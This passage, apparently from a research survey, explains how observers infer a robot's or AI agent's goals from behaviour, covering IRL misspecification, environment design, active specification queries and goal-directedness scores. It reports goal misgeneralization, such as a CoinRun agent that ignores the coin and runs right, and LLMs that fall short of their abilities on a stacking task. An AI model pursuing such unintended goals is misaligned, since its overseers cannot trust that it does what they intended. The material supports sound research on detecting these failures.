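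Inference with the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most error about how the robot chooses its actions. For example, if a robot takes the best action 60% of the time and divides the rest in some strange way, the observer still finds a reward with the correct optimal policies. The guarantee fails if the robot usually takes the wrong turn at even one junction. It can also fail if the robot follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, as some trained robots do, because such a robot can have a high probability of taking a suboptimal action if many good options follow it.

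None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The 2023 analysis counts any difference in the best policies as a failure, so it can't distinguish a small mistake from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

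For example, a robot can drive straight to the charger or go over a mat. From the mat, it can only continue to the charger, where the run ends. Its true reward is 1 for driving straight there and 0 for each move on the mat route, and its discount factor is 0.90. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.91 and considers a reward of 182 for driving onto the mat and −200 for driving off it.

| | Straight to the charger | Over the mat |
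|---|---|---|
| True reward, γ = 0.90 | 1 | 0 |
| Inferred reward, γ = 0.91 | 1 | 182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0 |
| Inferred reward, γ = 0.90 | 1 | 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2 |

The inferred reward gives both routes their true values under the observer's discount factor, so it fits the robot's behaviour perfectly, but it makes the mat the better route under the robot's real discount factor. If the observer's error in the discount factor were 0.001 instead of 0.01, rewards about ten times as large would cause the same problem.

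Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem by shifting reward between outcomes, as with the robot that crossed the wet floor. In an example from Skalse and Abate, two rewards are equivalent if a grid is slippery, but if it isn't, they are opposites, with one favouring going right and the other going left.

Small errors in the observed action probabilities can matter too. Suppose that north is better than east by 0.02 under one reward and worse by 0.02 under another. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational robot goes north 50.5% of the time under the first and 49.5% under the second. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart reliably. Excluding very small rewards doesn't remove the problem, because large rewards can cancel out and leave a tiny difference between the actions.

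These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward can fit the data, but not that an IRL method will usually return one. A method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to return 182 and −200 for the mat. If the observer knows that only one transition has any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so an error in it does no harm. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues on models of human biases. In these experiments, a wrong behaviour model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but a more accurate model reduced them.

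A robot's discount factor, unlike a person's, may be recorded in a training file. The transition probabilities are harder to determine. If engineers trained the robot in a simulator where wheels never slip, it may act as if its wheels won't slip on a real floor either. An observer who carefully measures the real floor and uses those measurements in the model would then have the wrong transition probabilities for explaining the robot's actions.

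### Mistaken beliefs that look like goals

Suppose a walking robot needs a fresh battery. Someone has taken all the batteries from charger A, while charger B is full. The robot walks past B to A. It may want a battery and have an outdated map, or its task may be to inspect A. An observer who assumes that the robot knows what the observer knows will tend to conclude that it wants to be at A.

In this example, the observer thinks there is a 90% chance the robot wants a battery and a 10% chance it is inspecting A. There is also a 20% chance that its map is out of date, whatever its goal. The robot walks to A 90% of the time if that suits its goal and beliefs, and 5% of the time otherwise.

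| Explanation | Prior | Probability of walking to A | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a battery, correct map | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Wants a battery, outdated map | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Inspecting A, either map | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The observer should still assign a 69% probability to the robot wanting a battery. An observer who assumed the map was correct would assign only 33%. The result depends heavily on the prior probability that the map is out of date. If only 2% of maps were out of date, the 69% would fall to 40%.

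If the map never updates, the robot may walk to the empty charger every day. Each visit is equally probable whether the robot has an outdated map or an inspection task, so repeated visits don't change the odds between the two explanations. The robot's behavior after finding no batteries is more informative, since a robot that then goes to B probably wanted a battery.

Beliefs and rewards are hard to separate because an agent's choices depend on both. A robot that is certain it will get a battery it values at 5 assigns the trip the same expected value as a robot that sees a 50% chance of getting a battery it values at 10. An observer who doesn't know which probability the robot uses can't tell from this choice how much it values the battery.

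### Predicting an agent with unknown beliefs

Even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict what an agent will do in a new place. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt calculate how much uncertainty remains. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it has a model of cause and effect, and this model correctly predicts the results of each decision in the environment where the observer watched it. They call this *grounding*.
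- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer can record the agent's utility, here a number between 0 and 1, along with its decisions and the circumstances.

The observer must also have seen the results of every decision, including poor ones, which could happen if the agent explored before settling on a policy.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to give patients the best chance of recovery. In the original environment, 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half of them. In the new environment, everyone also takes a second drug that gives them high blood pressure.

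The original data show what the treatments do for patients whose blood pressure was already high, but not what would happen to the other 60% if a drug raised their blood pressure, because whatever keeps it lower may also affect how they respond to treatment. With treatment 1, the success rate in the new environment could be anywhere from 40%, if it fails for all of these other patients, to 100%. With treatment 0, it could be from 20% to 80%. The AI might believe anything in these ranges, so the advantage it expects from treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

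If 90% of the original patients had high blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them, treatment 1 would succeed at least 90% of the time in the new environment and treatment 0 at most 55%. The observer could then predict that the AI would choose treatment 1. Data from more environments can also narrow the ranges.

Bellot and colleagues then vary the assumptions. For each treatment, the table shows the smallest advantage over the other that the AI might see in it. The observer can predict the AI's choice only if one of these numbers is above zero.

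| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model fits the original environment exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's model may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with a good recorded result at least 90% of the time | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Patients are older and 90% have high blood pressure, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
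| Something about blood pressure has changed, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The result in the last row applies no matter what data the observer has. If the agent knows that something has changed and the observer has no information about how, past behaviour rules out nothing. The row about the AI's own measure of health corresponds to the network that learned to follow green signs. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can still set limits in that case, but only by assuming how closely the two goals agree.

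This mathematical result covers AI agents in general, so it applies to robots if its assumptions hold. A warehouse robot that has only met wet floors while cleaners were at work is in a similar position to the medical AI. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it would attribute a delay to the water or to the cleaners, so we can't tell from it which route the robot would choose after a leak.

### Inferring biases together with goals

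The observer can include beliefs and planning flaws in the hypotheses along with goals. One hypothesis might be that the robot wants a battery and has an outdated map. The observer then compares the hypotheses using Bayes' rule, as in the empty charger example. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, who infer people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a short way ahead.

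Modelling a robot's planning bias can prevent a serious error in inferring its goal. Suppose a robot that plans only two moves ahead takes the same wrong turn on each of three runs. Under a model that treats the robot's mistakes as random, each turn might be 7.4 times as probable if the robot had the wrong goal as if it had the right one. Treating the turns as independent evidence would then favour the wrong goal by about 400 to 1. A model that includes short-sighted planning could explain all three turns with a single flaw.

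This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the observer has chosen which flaws to consider and given them priors. The method can't identify a flaw outside that list, and a very flexible list would allow the reversed planner again.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers demonstrators who pay more attention to some things than others. A person who carries a cup close to a laptop may not care about the laptop or may not have thought about it. The robot can ask for more demonstrations in which the person pays attention to the neglected feature. It then infers one reward from both sets, assuming that the person was much more careful about that feature in the second set. Someone studying a robot can't usually ask it to pay attention, but a missing sensor creates the same ambiguity, because a robot that can't detect carpet crosses it as readily as one whose goal doesn't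 involve avoiding it.

Another approach is to study the agent on tasks where its goal is known, and infer from its actions how it plans or what it believes. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues describe several examples in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025). Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known rewards to infer people's mistaken beliefs about how their actions affected the world. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a network to imitate an agent's planner, then searched for the reward that would make the network produce a newly observed policy.

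### Learning the link from examples

Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner and train a network to go directly from behaviour to reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (SRI) works as follows:

1. Collect many tasks. For each one, record traces of the agent's behaviour and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards.
2. Train one network to turn a few traces into a list of numbers that represents the task.
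3. Train a second network, together with the first, to predict the reward of any state from that list.
4. For a new task, give the first network traces without any rewards, and use the second to predict the reward in each state.

The labelled states don't need to appear in the traces. They should cover every part of the world that a robot might later explore while learning from the predicted reward.

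The agent doesn't have to be competent, as long as it behaves the same way during the network's training and later use. If it always walks to the point opposite its goal, the network can learn to reverse the direction. Examples with known goals therefore let the network learn how the agent's actions relate to its goal, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be learned from behaviour alone.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, a sufficiently powerful network and successful training, SRI's predictions approach the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the traces. This average is the best possible basis for choosing a policy from those traces, but it doesn't identify the goal if several goals lead to the same behaviour. If half of the robots that walk to charger A go there for a battery and half go to inspect the charger, SRI will predict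 a mixture of the two rewards.

The main tests used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. SRI normally received 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 traces and 10,000 labelled states. The researchers then trained a new policy on each inferred reward and measured how close the policy came to the true goal. A score of 1 means it reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer than where it started.

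In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere. The recorded agent only reached towards the goal and never picked anything up. Policies trained on SRI's rewards scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods, which assume the agent is doing the task well, scored zero or less.

Another test used an agent that circled around the wrong position. The table shows how the score depended on the amount of training data.

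| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The harder task needed far more data. When the labelled states did not include places that the new policy could reach, SRI sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there, and the policy learned to go to those places instead of the goal.

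Schwarzer and colleagues also compared SRI with Rohin Shah and colleagues' method on small grid worlds. The simulated agents had six kinds of planning behaviour, with and without added noise, and the observer knew their full policies. With about 5,000 training examples, SRI matched or beat the older method in every case. The older method learns a planner and then inverts it, and errors at either step may explain the difference.

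All the recorded agents were simulated, and the researchers had chosen their goals. A robot manufacturer could produce similar data by training many robots on different rewards and recording what they do. SRI could then suggest the reward behind another robot's behaviour, if that robot came from the same training process and had a similar range of goals. A robot with an unusual fault would be outside that range, and SRI's guarantee would not cover it.

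The labels would also be less certain than in Meta-World. The manufacturer knows which reward it used to train each robot, but not whether the robot learned to pursue it. If the training robots had all learned to follow green signs but were all labeled "reach the charger", SRI would learn to interpret following green signs as trying to reach the charger, and would give the same wrong explanation for the next robot.

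## Choosing new tests that separate rival specifications

Moving a green sign away from the charger it marks could show whether a robot has learned to go to the sign or to the charger. An observer can separate any two specifications that fit a robot's record in the same way, by finding a scene in which they predict different actions and watching what the robot does.

If the robot in the grid world takes the shortest route its specification allows, four specifications still fit its detour to the drying tile. The table shows what each one predicts in two new scenes. In the first, the observer removes the water. In the second, the observer keeps the water but moves the charger, so that the shortest route to it crosses lava and a longer route goes around the lava.

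| Specification | Water removed | Charger moved |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, but not while wet | Straight to the charger | Across the lava |
| Recharge, but not while wet, and avoid lava | Straight to the charger | Around the lava |
| Visit the drying tile, then recharge | By way of the drying tile | Across the lava |
| Visit the drying tile, then recharge, and avoid lava | By way of the drying tile | Around the lava |

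Together, the two new scenes separate all four specifications. The observer could also make both changes at once and need only one run. But if the robot then stopped halfway, the observer would struggle to tell which change had made it stop.

A robot that goes around lava may have an absolute rule against touching it, or may only assign a finite penalty to touching it. If the detour takes five extra moves and each move has a penalty of 1, the robot's choice shows only that the penalty for touching lava is greater than 5. The observer can test further by lengthening the detour. If the robot eventually crosses the lava, the number of extra moves at which it first crosses measures the penalty. If it never crosses, the penalty is greater than the number of extra moves in the longest detour tried.

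### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed that a single change to the environment can reveal a lot about an agent's goal. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" predicted the same behaviour.

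The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An observer who only counted coins could have missed this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, while a baseline agent, included to show how often a player picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the trained agent's result might look like a partly learned goal. The small difference could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To interpret a test, the observer needs to know what result each rival specification would produce.

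After the coin was moved, the agent's goal was still ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept moving right. This counts against "reach the wall" as the goal and supports "move right".

Other tests in the paper separated different pairs of goals. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and picked the gem 89% of the time. Another agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

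The training scenes can suggest which tests to try first. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. An observer who can see the training scenes should therefore look for things that always occurred together, like the chargers and the green signs.

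A new scene can also confuse a robot without revealing a different goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest comparing the explanation that the robot is pursuing some goal from a list with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule that responds only to what is in front of it. They tried this on paths they had generated in a 20-by-20 grid. The goal-directed explanation had a probability above 99.9% when a path led efficiently to the goal's old location, and about 7% when a path wandered at random because the agent had only memorised one route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

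### How far new environments can identify a reward

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward by choosing the environments it acts in. The paper calls an ambiguity *experimental* if some environment would separate the rival rewards, as in CoinRun, and *representational* if the rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every environment.

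Amin and Singh prove that, when rewards depend only on the state and the task never ends, the only representational ambiguity comes from rescaling the rewards or adding the same number to all of them. A constant reward still fits any behaviour, so the observer has to assume that the agent's reward is not constant.

Their method for finding the reward has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. Pair the states up, and let the agent either stay where it is forever or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which it prefers. The winners go through to the next environment, as in a knockout tournament, and a similar tournament finds the worst state.
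2. Measure the other states on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In each state, let the agent either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent.

Suppose the charger is the best state and lava is the worst. On a plain tile, the robot accepts a gamble with a 70% chance of the charger but refuses one with a 60% chance, so the plain tile's reward is between 0.6 and 0.7. Each gamble halves the remaining range, and one environment can offer a gamble in every state at once. With 16 states, the two tournaments take four environments each, and measuring every reward to within 0.01 takes six more, for a total of 14. The number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

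The result requires an agent that always acts optimally and an observer who sees which action it would take in every state. The observer must also be free to set any transition probabilities, such as giving a move a 40% chance of leaving the robot on lava forever. Observers rarely have that freedom outside a simulator.

The agent must also know how each new environment works and plan for it. A robot with a route planner can do this if the observer gives it the new map. A trained network like the one in CoinRun can't, because it relies on behavior it learned in training. Retraining it in each environment could help it adapt, but the retrained network might not have the same goal as the original. No set of environments is enough to identify the goal if the observer knows nothing about how the robot plans.

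### When the observer can only move walls

Amin and Singh also considered an observer who can only add or remove walls in a maze. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x, sometimes passing through another square, y. It may value only x, or also value y a little. New walls show that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If the agent stays wherever it arrives and has a discount factor of 0.8, choosing y at exactly 4 steps over x at exactly 11 shows that it values y at more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the value of x.

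For each candidate maze, their algorithm counts how many of the surviving rewards each possible result would rule out. It then picks the maze whose least informative result rules out the most rewards. In practice, it estimates these counts from samples and compares only ten random mazes at a time.

The researchers tested the maze-choosing algorithm on simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They measured the largest error in any square's inferred reward. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of many settings. After 25 mazes, it was 0.27 when the algorithm chose them and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. The algorithm reached 0.97 after 16 mazes. A follow-up paper, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), focuses more on generalising to new tasks.

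### When two environments are enough

Noisy behaviour contains more information than optimal behaviour, so the observer may need fewer environments. In the three-state line from earlier, the original reward was 1 for entering s2 and the shaped reward was 4.5 for moving from s0 to s1. Suppose the robot receives these rewards for attempting the move, whether or not it succeeds. If the observer makes the wheels slip on half of the attempts to leave s0, a robot with the original reward still heads for s2, but a robot with the shaped reward does best by shuttling between s0 and s1 forever, because it collects 4.5 for every attempt to leave s0.

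If the reward can depend on where the robot lands, a failed attempt doesn't necessarily give a reward of 4.5, and tests that keep the discount factor the same can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. The results below therefore apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) found that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward of a soft-optimal agent up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that an observer can check. In one environment, every reward that fits the observed policy π is a shaped version of the log-policy reward:

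r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where λ is the weight on randomness and v(s) is the soft value of state s, which the observer doesn't know. In a second environment, the same reward must satisfy the same formula with a new policy and new values. Setting the two expressions equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. If there are |S| states, the unknowns are the 2|S| values.

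Adding a constant to the reward shifts all the values without changing either policy, so the equations can determine the reward only up to a constant. They do so if and only if their coefficient matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that many of the equations are independent. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 random cases with 18 states and five actions, each giving 90 equations for 36 unknowns. The rank was 35 every time, as required. In a 100-square grid, changing how often moves went astray was enough to determine the reward up to a constant, and so was observing two agents with different discount factors.

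The observer has to know the transition probabilities, and small errors in them can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a stricter condition that still holds if the errors are below a known limit.

No number of environments is enough to fully identify a robot's reward if part of the state changes independently of the robot. For example, a delivery robot's actions would never reveal a reward for windy weather, because the robot can't change the wind. This uncertainty may not matter for predicting behaviour. In a simulated windy grid, observing four agents that had experienced different wind patterns was enough to predict the best behaviour under other patterns, although the reward remained uncertain.

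### Choosing the most useful test

An observer can rank possible scenes by *expected information gain*, which is the observer's current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after the test. If the four specifications in the grid world are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, equivalent to two unanswered yes-or-no questions. Repeating the original scene would gain nothing. Removing the water would settle one of the questions and so gain 1 bit, though the gain falls to 0.53 bits if the robot takes the wrong one of the two routes 10% of the time.

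Information gain counts every difference between specifications, including those that would never affect what the robot does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) use a measure that ignores such differences in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each possible environment, they find the policy that does best on average across the surviving rewards. They then calculate the expected loss from using that policy instead of the best one for the true reward, and choose the environment where this loss is largest. A maze that can't be solved scores zero because knowing the reward wouldn't help there.

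The experiment used a maze with three goal squares and several strips of lava. The observer could move obstacles and saw two runs in each maze. In a fixed maze, the agent always went to the nearest goal, so the other two never showed up in the data. After three well-chosen mazes, the method had found all three goals and the lava. Placing obstacles at random didn't work, partly because some of the random mazes had no route to a goal.

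Choosing environments carefully helped in only some of the paper's larger simulations. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained new policies on the inferred rewards and tested them in unfamiliar environments. They scored the policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches the expert. In a continuous maze, policies scored 71 with chosen environments and 53 with random ones. For two of the three simulated robot bodies, random environments did slightly better, but the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers designed the method for human demonstrators, whose time is expensive. For a robot in a simulator, running many random environments may take less computation than calculating the best one.

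The same approach can help find out how an agent plans. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated agents that looked one, two or three steps ahead. The agents paid to reveal hidden values in a branching tree and then chose a path through it. In a tree with two levels, all three kinds of agent behaved alike, so the test gave no information about how far ahead an agent looked. Trees with six levels, the deepest tested, gave the most information.

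Dubey and colleagues conclude that the environment with the highest expected gain does not always produce the most accurate inference. In one comparison, the inference was right 100% of the time with a five-level tree and 67% with a six-level tree. But every accuracy in that comparison is a multiple of one third, so it probably used very few datasets. In what appears to be a larger set of simulations, the inference was slightly more accurate with the six-level tree, at 72% compared with 69%. An observer could use tests like these to detect short-sighted planning before inferring a robot's goal. Dubey and colleagues did not study how to choose each test based on earlier results, which they leave to future work.

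### Asking someone who knows the specification

If the observer can consult someone who knows what the robot should do, it can ask for verdicts on runs that never happened. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* uses this approach for temporal-logic formulas. The person answering, called the teacher, doesn't need to understand logic and only has to say whether a run is acceptable:

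1. Ask the teacher to label a few initial traces.
2. List every formula up to a chosen size that agrees with the labels, and take one of the smallest as the current hypothesis.
3. Pick a rival from the list and search for a trace that satisfies one of the two formulas but not the other.
4. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent, so drop the rival without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, ask the teacher to label the trace, and remove every formula that disagrees with the answer. If this removes the hypothesis, the rival takes its place.
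6. Stop when no remaining formula differs from the hypothesis on any trace.

Suppose the hypothesis is ◇dryer and the rival is ¬charger U dryer. The search tries short traces first and finds one in which the robot recharges and then visits the drying tile. This trace satisfies the hypothesis but not the rival, so the teacher's answer eliminates one of them, along with any other formula that misclassifies it.

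The paper's main example is a robot that picks up and delivers objects. The correct formula is □(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), where X means "at the next step". Every pickup must lead to a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. At one point, the method's hypothesis requires a later delivery but allows a second pickup first. The method presents the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver" to the teacher, who rejects it, and the method then adopts the correct formula. With a hint from the teacher in ordinary language, that the object should be delivered after a pickup, the method needed 16 labelled traces, including two at the start. Without the hint, it needed 20.

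The tests covered 36 formulas, 20 with unrestricted traces and 16 in simulated environments where the traces had to be possible. The method started with ten labelled traces and found a correct formula every time, from as many as 5.1 million candidates. It needed an average of 6.2 additional labels with unrestricted traces and 2.5 in the environments.

The teacher was a program that already had the correct formula and never made a mistake. The method also received a size limit one above the size of the correct formula, which a real observer wouldn't know. For the largest formulas tested, raising the limit by one more increased the time for a run from about 8 seconds to about 70, and the longer run used 3.4 GB of memory.

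"Correct" also means correct only for the runs an environment allows. In a simulated taxi world, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" agree on every possible run, because the taxi can't deliver someone it hasn't picked up, so labeling more runs can't separate the two formulas unless the environment changes.

The results also show that searching for disagreements is worthwhile, because random tests can miss wrong formulas. A faster version of the method stopped if it found no disagreement with its top three rivals, and it often stopped too early. The researchers checked its answers with random tests. With unrestricted traces, 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. A robot moving at random seldom reaches situations where two similar formulas disagree.

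Using hints to narrow the list of formulas reduced the number of labels by up to 16% when the hints were correct, but it reduced the success rate to between 54% and 74% when they were wrong. Wrong hints did no harm when the method used them only to decide which rival formulas to compare first and then compared them all.

### A verdict is not an action

A teacher's labels describe what the teacher wants, which may not be what the robot is doing. If the CoinRun designers had labelled runs, they would have rejected any run that passed the coin and ended at the wall. The method would then have returned "reach the coin", which was the designers' goal but not the agent's. Labels are useful for finding out what a robot is supposed to do, and an observer can then check the robot's behaviour against that specification.

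To find out which specification the robot itself is following, the observer has to test it in a situation where the candidates differ. If one formula permits recharging while wet and another forbids it, the observer can wet the robot and put a charger beside it. If the robot deliberately recharges, the observer can rule out the stricter formula. If it drives past, that is weaker evidence for the stricter formula, because the robot's battery may be full or its charger sensor may be faulty. The observer can check for these explanations by drying the robot and repeating the test with everything else the same.

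### Asking about a neglected feature

An observer may suspect that the runs reveal too little about some feature without having two clear rival specifications to test. *Robots That Know What to Ask* gives a way to find such features. If people care about keeping a cup upright, its angle should vary little between their demonstrations. A feature they don't care about or have neglected, such as the cup's distance from a laptop, should vary more. The method simulates agents that do and don't care about each feature to estimate how much it should vary in each case. It uses a language model to discard features that are probably irrelevant, such as the position of a fork. The robot then asks for more demonstrations and names the feature they should clarify.

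Twelve people tried this with a real Franka robot arm, giving extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot attempt the task, or after it had named the feature. On a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst to the best behaviour, the extra demonstrations improved the inferred reward by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened it by 0.018 with no guidance and 0.016 after watching the robot. The difference was statistically reliable but small. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so the figures don't reflect mistakes it might make in identifying one. They also depend partly on the inference method, which gave extra weight to the named feature.

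Here the people were being observed, but an observer could look for the same pattern in a robot's runs. If the robot's distance from the laptop varies widely, the observer can put the laptop directly on the robot's shortest route. If the robot drives around the laptop, it can detect it and something makes it keep away. If the robot brushes past, the observer still has to check whether its sensors detected the laptop.

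## Checking for a goal inside the agent's network

If a robot brushes past a laptop, its network's activations may show whether it detected the laptop, and perhaps where it was heading. But any behaviour, even random driving, fits some reward, so an observer who looks for a goal will always find something to call one. The observer should therefore check whether a goal predicts the robot's behaviour better than chance before searching the network for one.

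### How much better than chance a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for this, which they call *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
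2. Predict the mouse's moves with the maximum-causal-entropy model, using whichever β predicts them best. With β = 0.69, the model moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, as the mouse does.
3. Average the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the mouse's actual moves. This is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
4. Subtract the same average for random guessing, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

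A mouse scores 0 if it moves at random and 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves, if it always goes to the cheese. The score also measures the strength of the evidence. If the mouse makes 20 such choices and goes towards the cheese in 16 of them, these choices are about 47 times as probable if the mouse is seeking the cheese as if it is moving at random.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. A high score therefore means that the mouse is unlikely to be getting or missing the cheese by accident, and the sign of β shows whether it pursues or avoids the cheese.

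If the observer doesn't know the utility function, it can search a whole class of them and keep the highest score. But if the class included functions that depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy would get the maximum score, for much the same reason that the log-policy reward fits every policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making utility depend on outcomes, such as the agent's position.

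The highest-scoring goal may not be the agent's real one. In one test, simulated agents crossed a windy grid beside a cliff to reach a goal region, which the researchers gradually enlarged. The score for the agents' actual reward fell as the region grew, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. But the highest score among the candidate goals stayed high, because the agents always went to the nearest part of the region. A goal made up of only those squares therefore predicted their behaviour better than the real goal did.

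The score also can't distinguish a goal from a means the agent always needs to achieve it. Suppose a robot's choices affect its battery only by determining whether it reaches the charger. MacDermott and colleagues prove that "be at the charger" must then score at least as high as "have a full battery". Because the score covers only the situations the robot encounters, two nearly identical policies can also score very differently if their first moves lead to different parts of the map.

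### Separating effort from ability

A robot that misses its goal may be clumsy rather than aimless. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

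A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than random. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 17 cm, and the agent builds a tower of 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

To estimate the agent's full ability, the researchers test each skill separately. In the tower task, the agent can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains random error. The researchers first ask the agent only to estimate the height of one block, then simulate the tower it would build if it always measured that accurately.

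The agents were eight language models available in early 2025, which stacked simulated blocks. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of its full abilities.

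A low score can also mean that the agent is pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they point out that training may also have taught models to finish quickly. The same calculation could work for a robot if the observer can test its skills separately. For example, the observer could compare how precisely the robot docks in a docking test with how precisely it docks at the end of a delivery.

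### Whether the goal is in the agent or the description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be objective. In their view, it shows only how well the observer's chosen model fits the agent. They support this with several arguments:

- **Outcomes depend on the model.** If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves, so optimal and random behaviour look the same. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer defines the outcomes.
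- **Goals have no natural level of detail.** The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, food, or cheese right now.
- **Other agents complicate the calculation.** If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.
- **Goals may not be fully inside the agent.** A mouse may be searching for cheese while registering only that it wants something yellow.
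- **Different mechanisms can produce the same goal.** A pattern that indicates a goal in one network may mean nothing in another.

They also tested the last point by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance.

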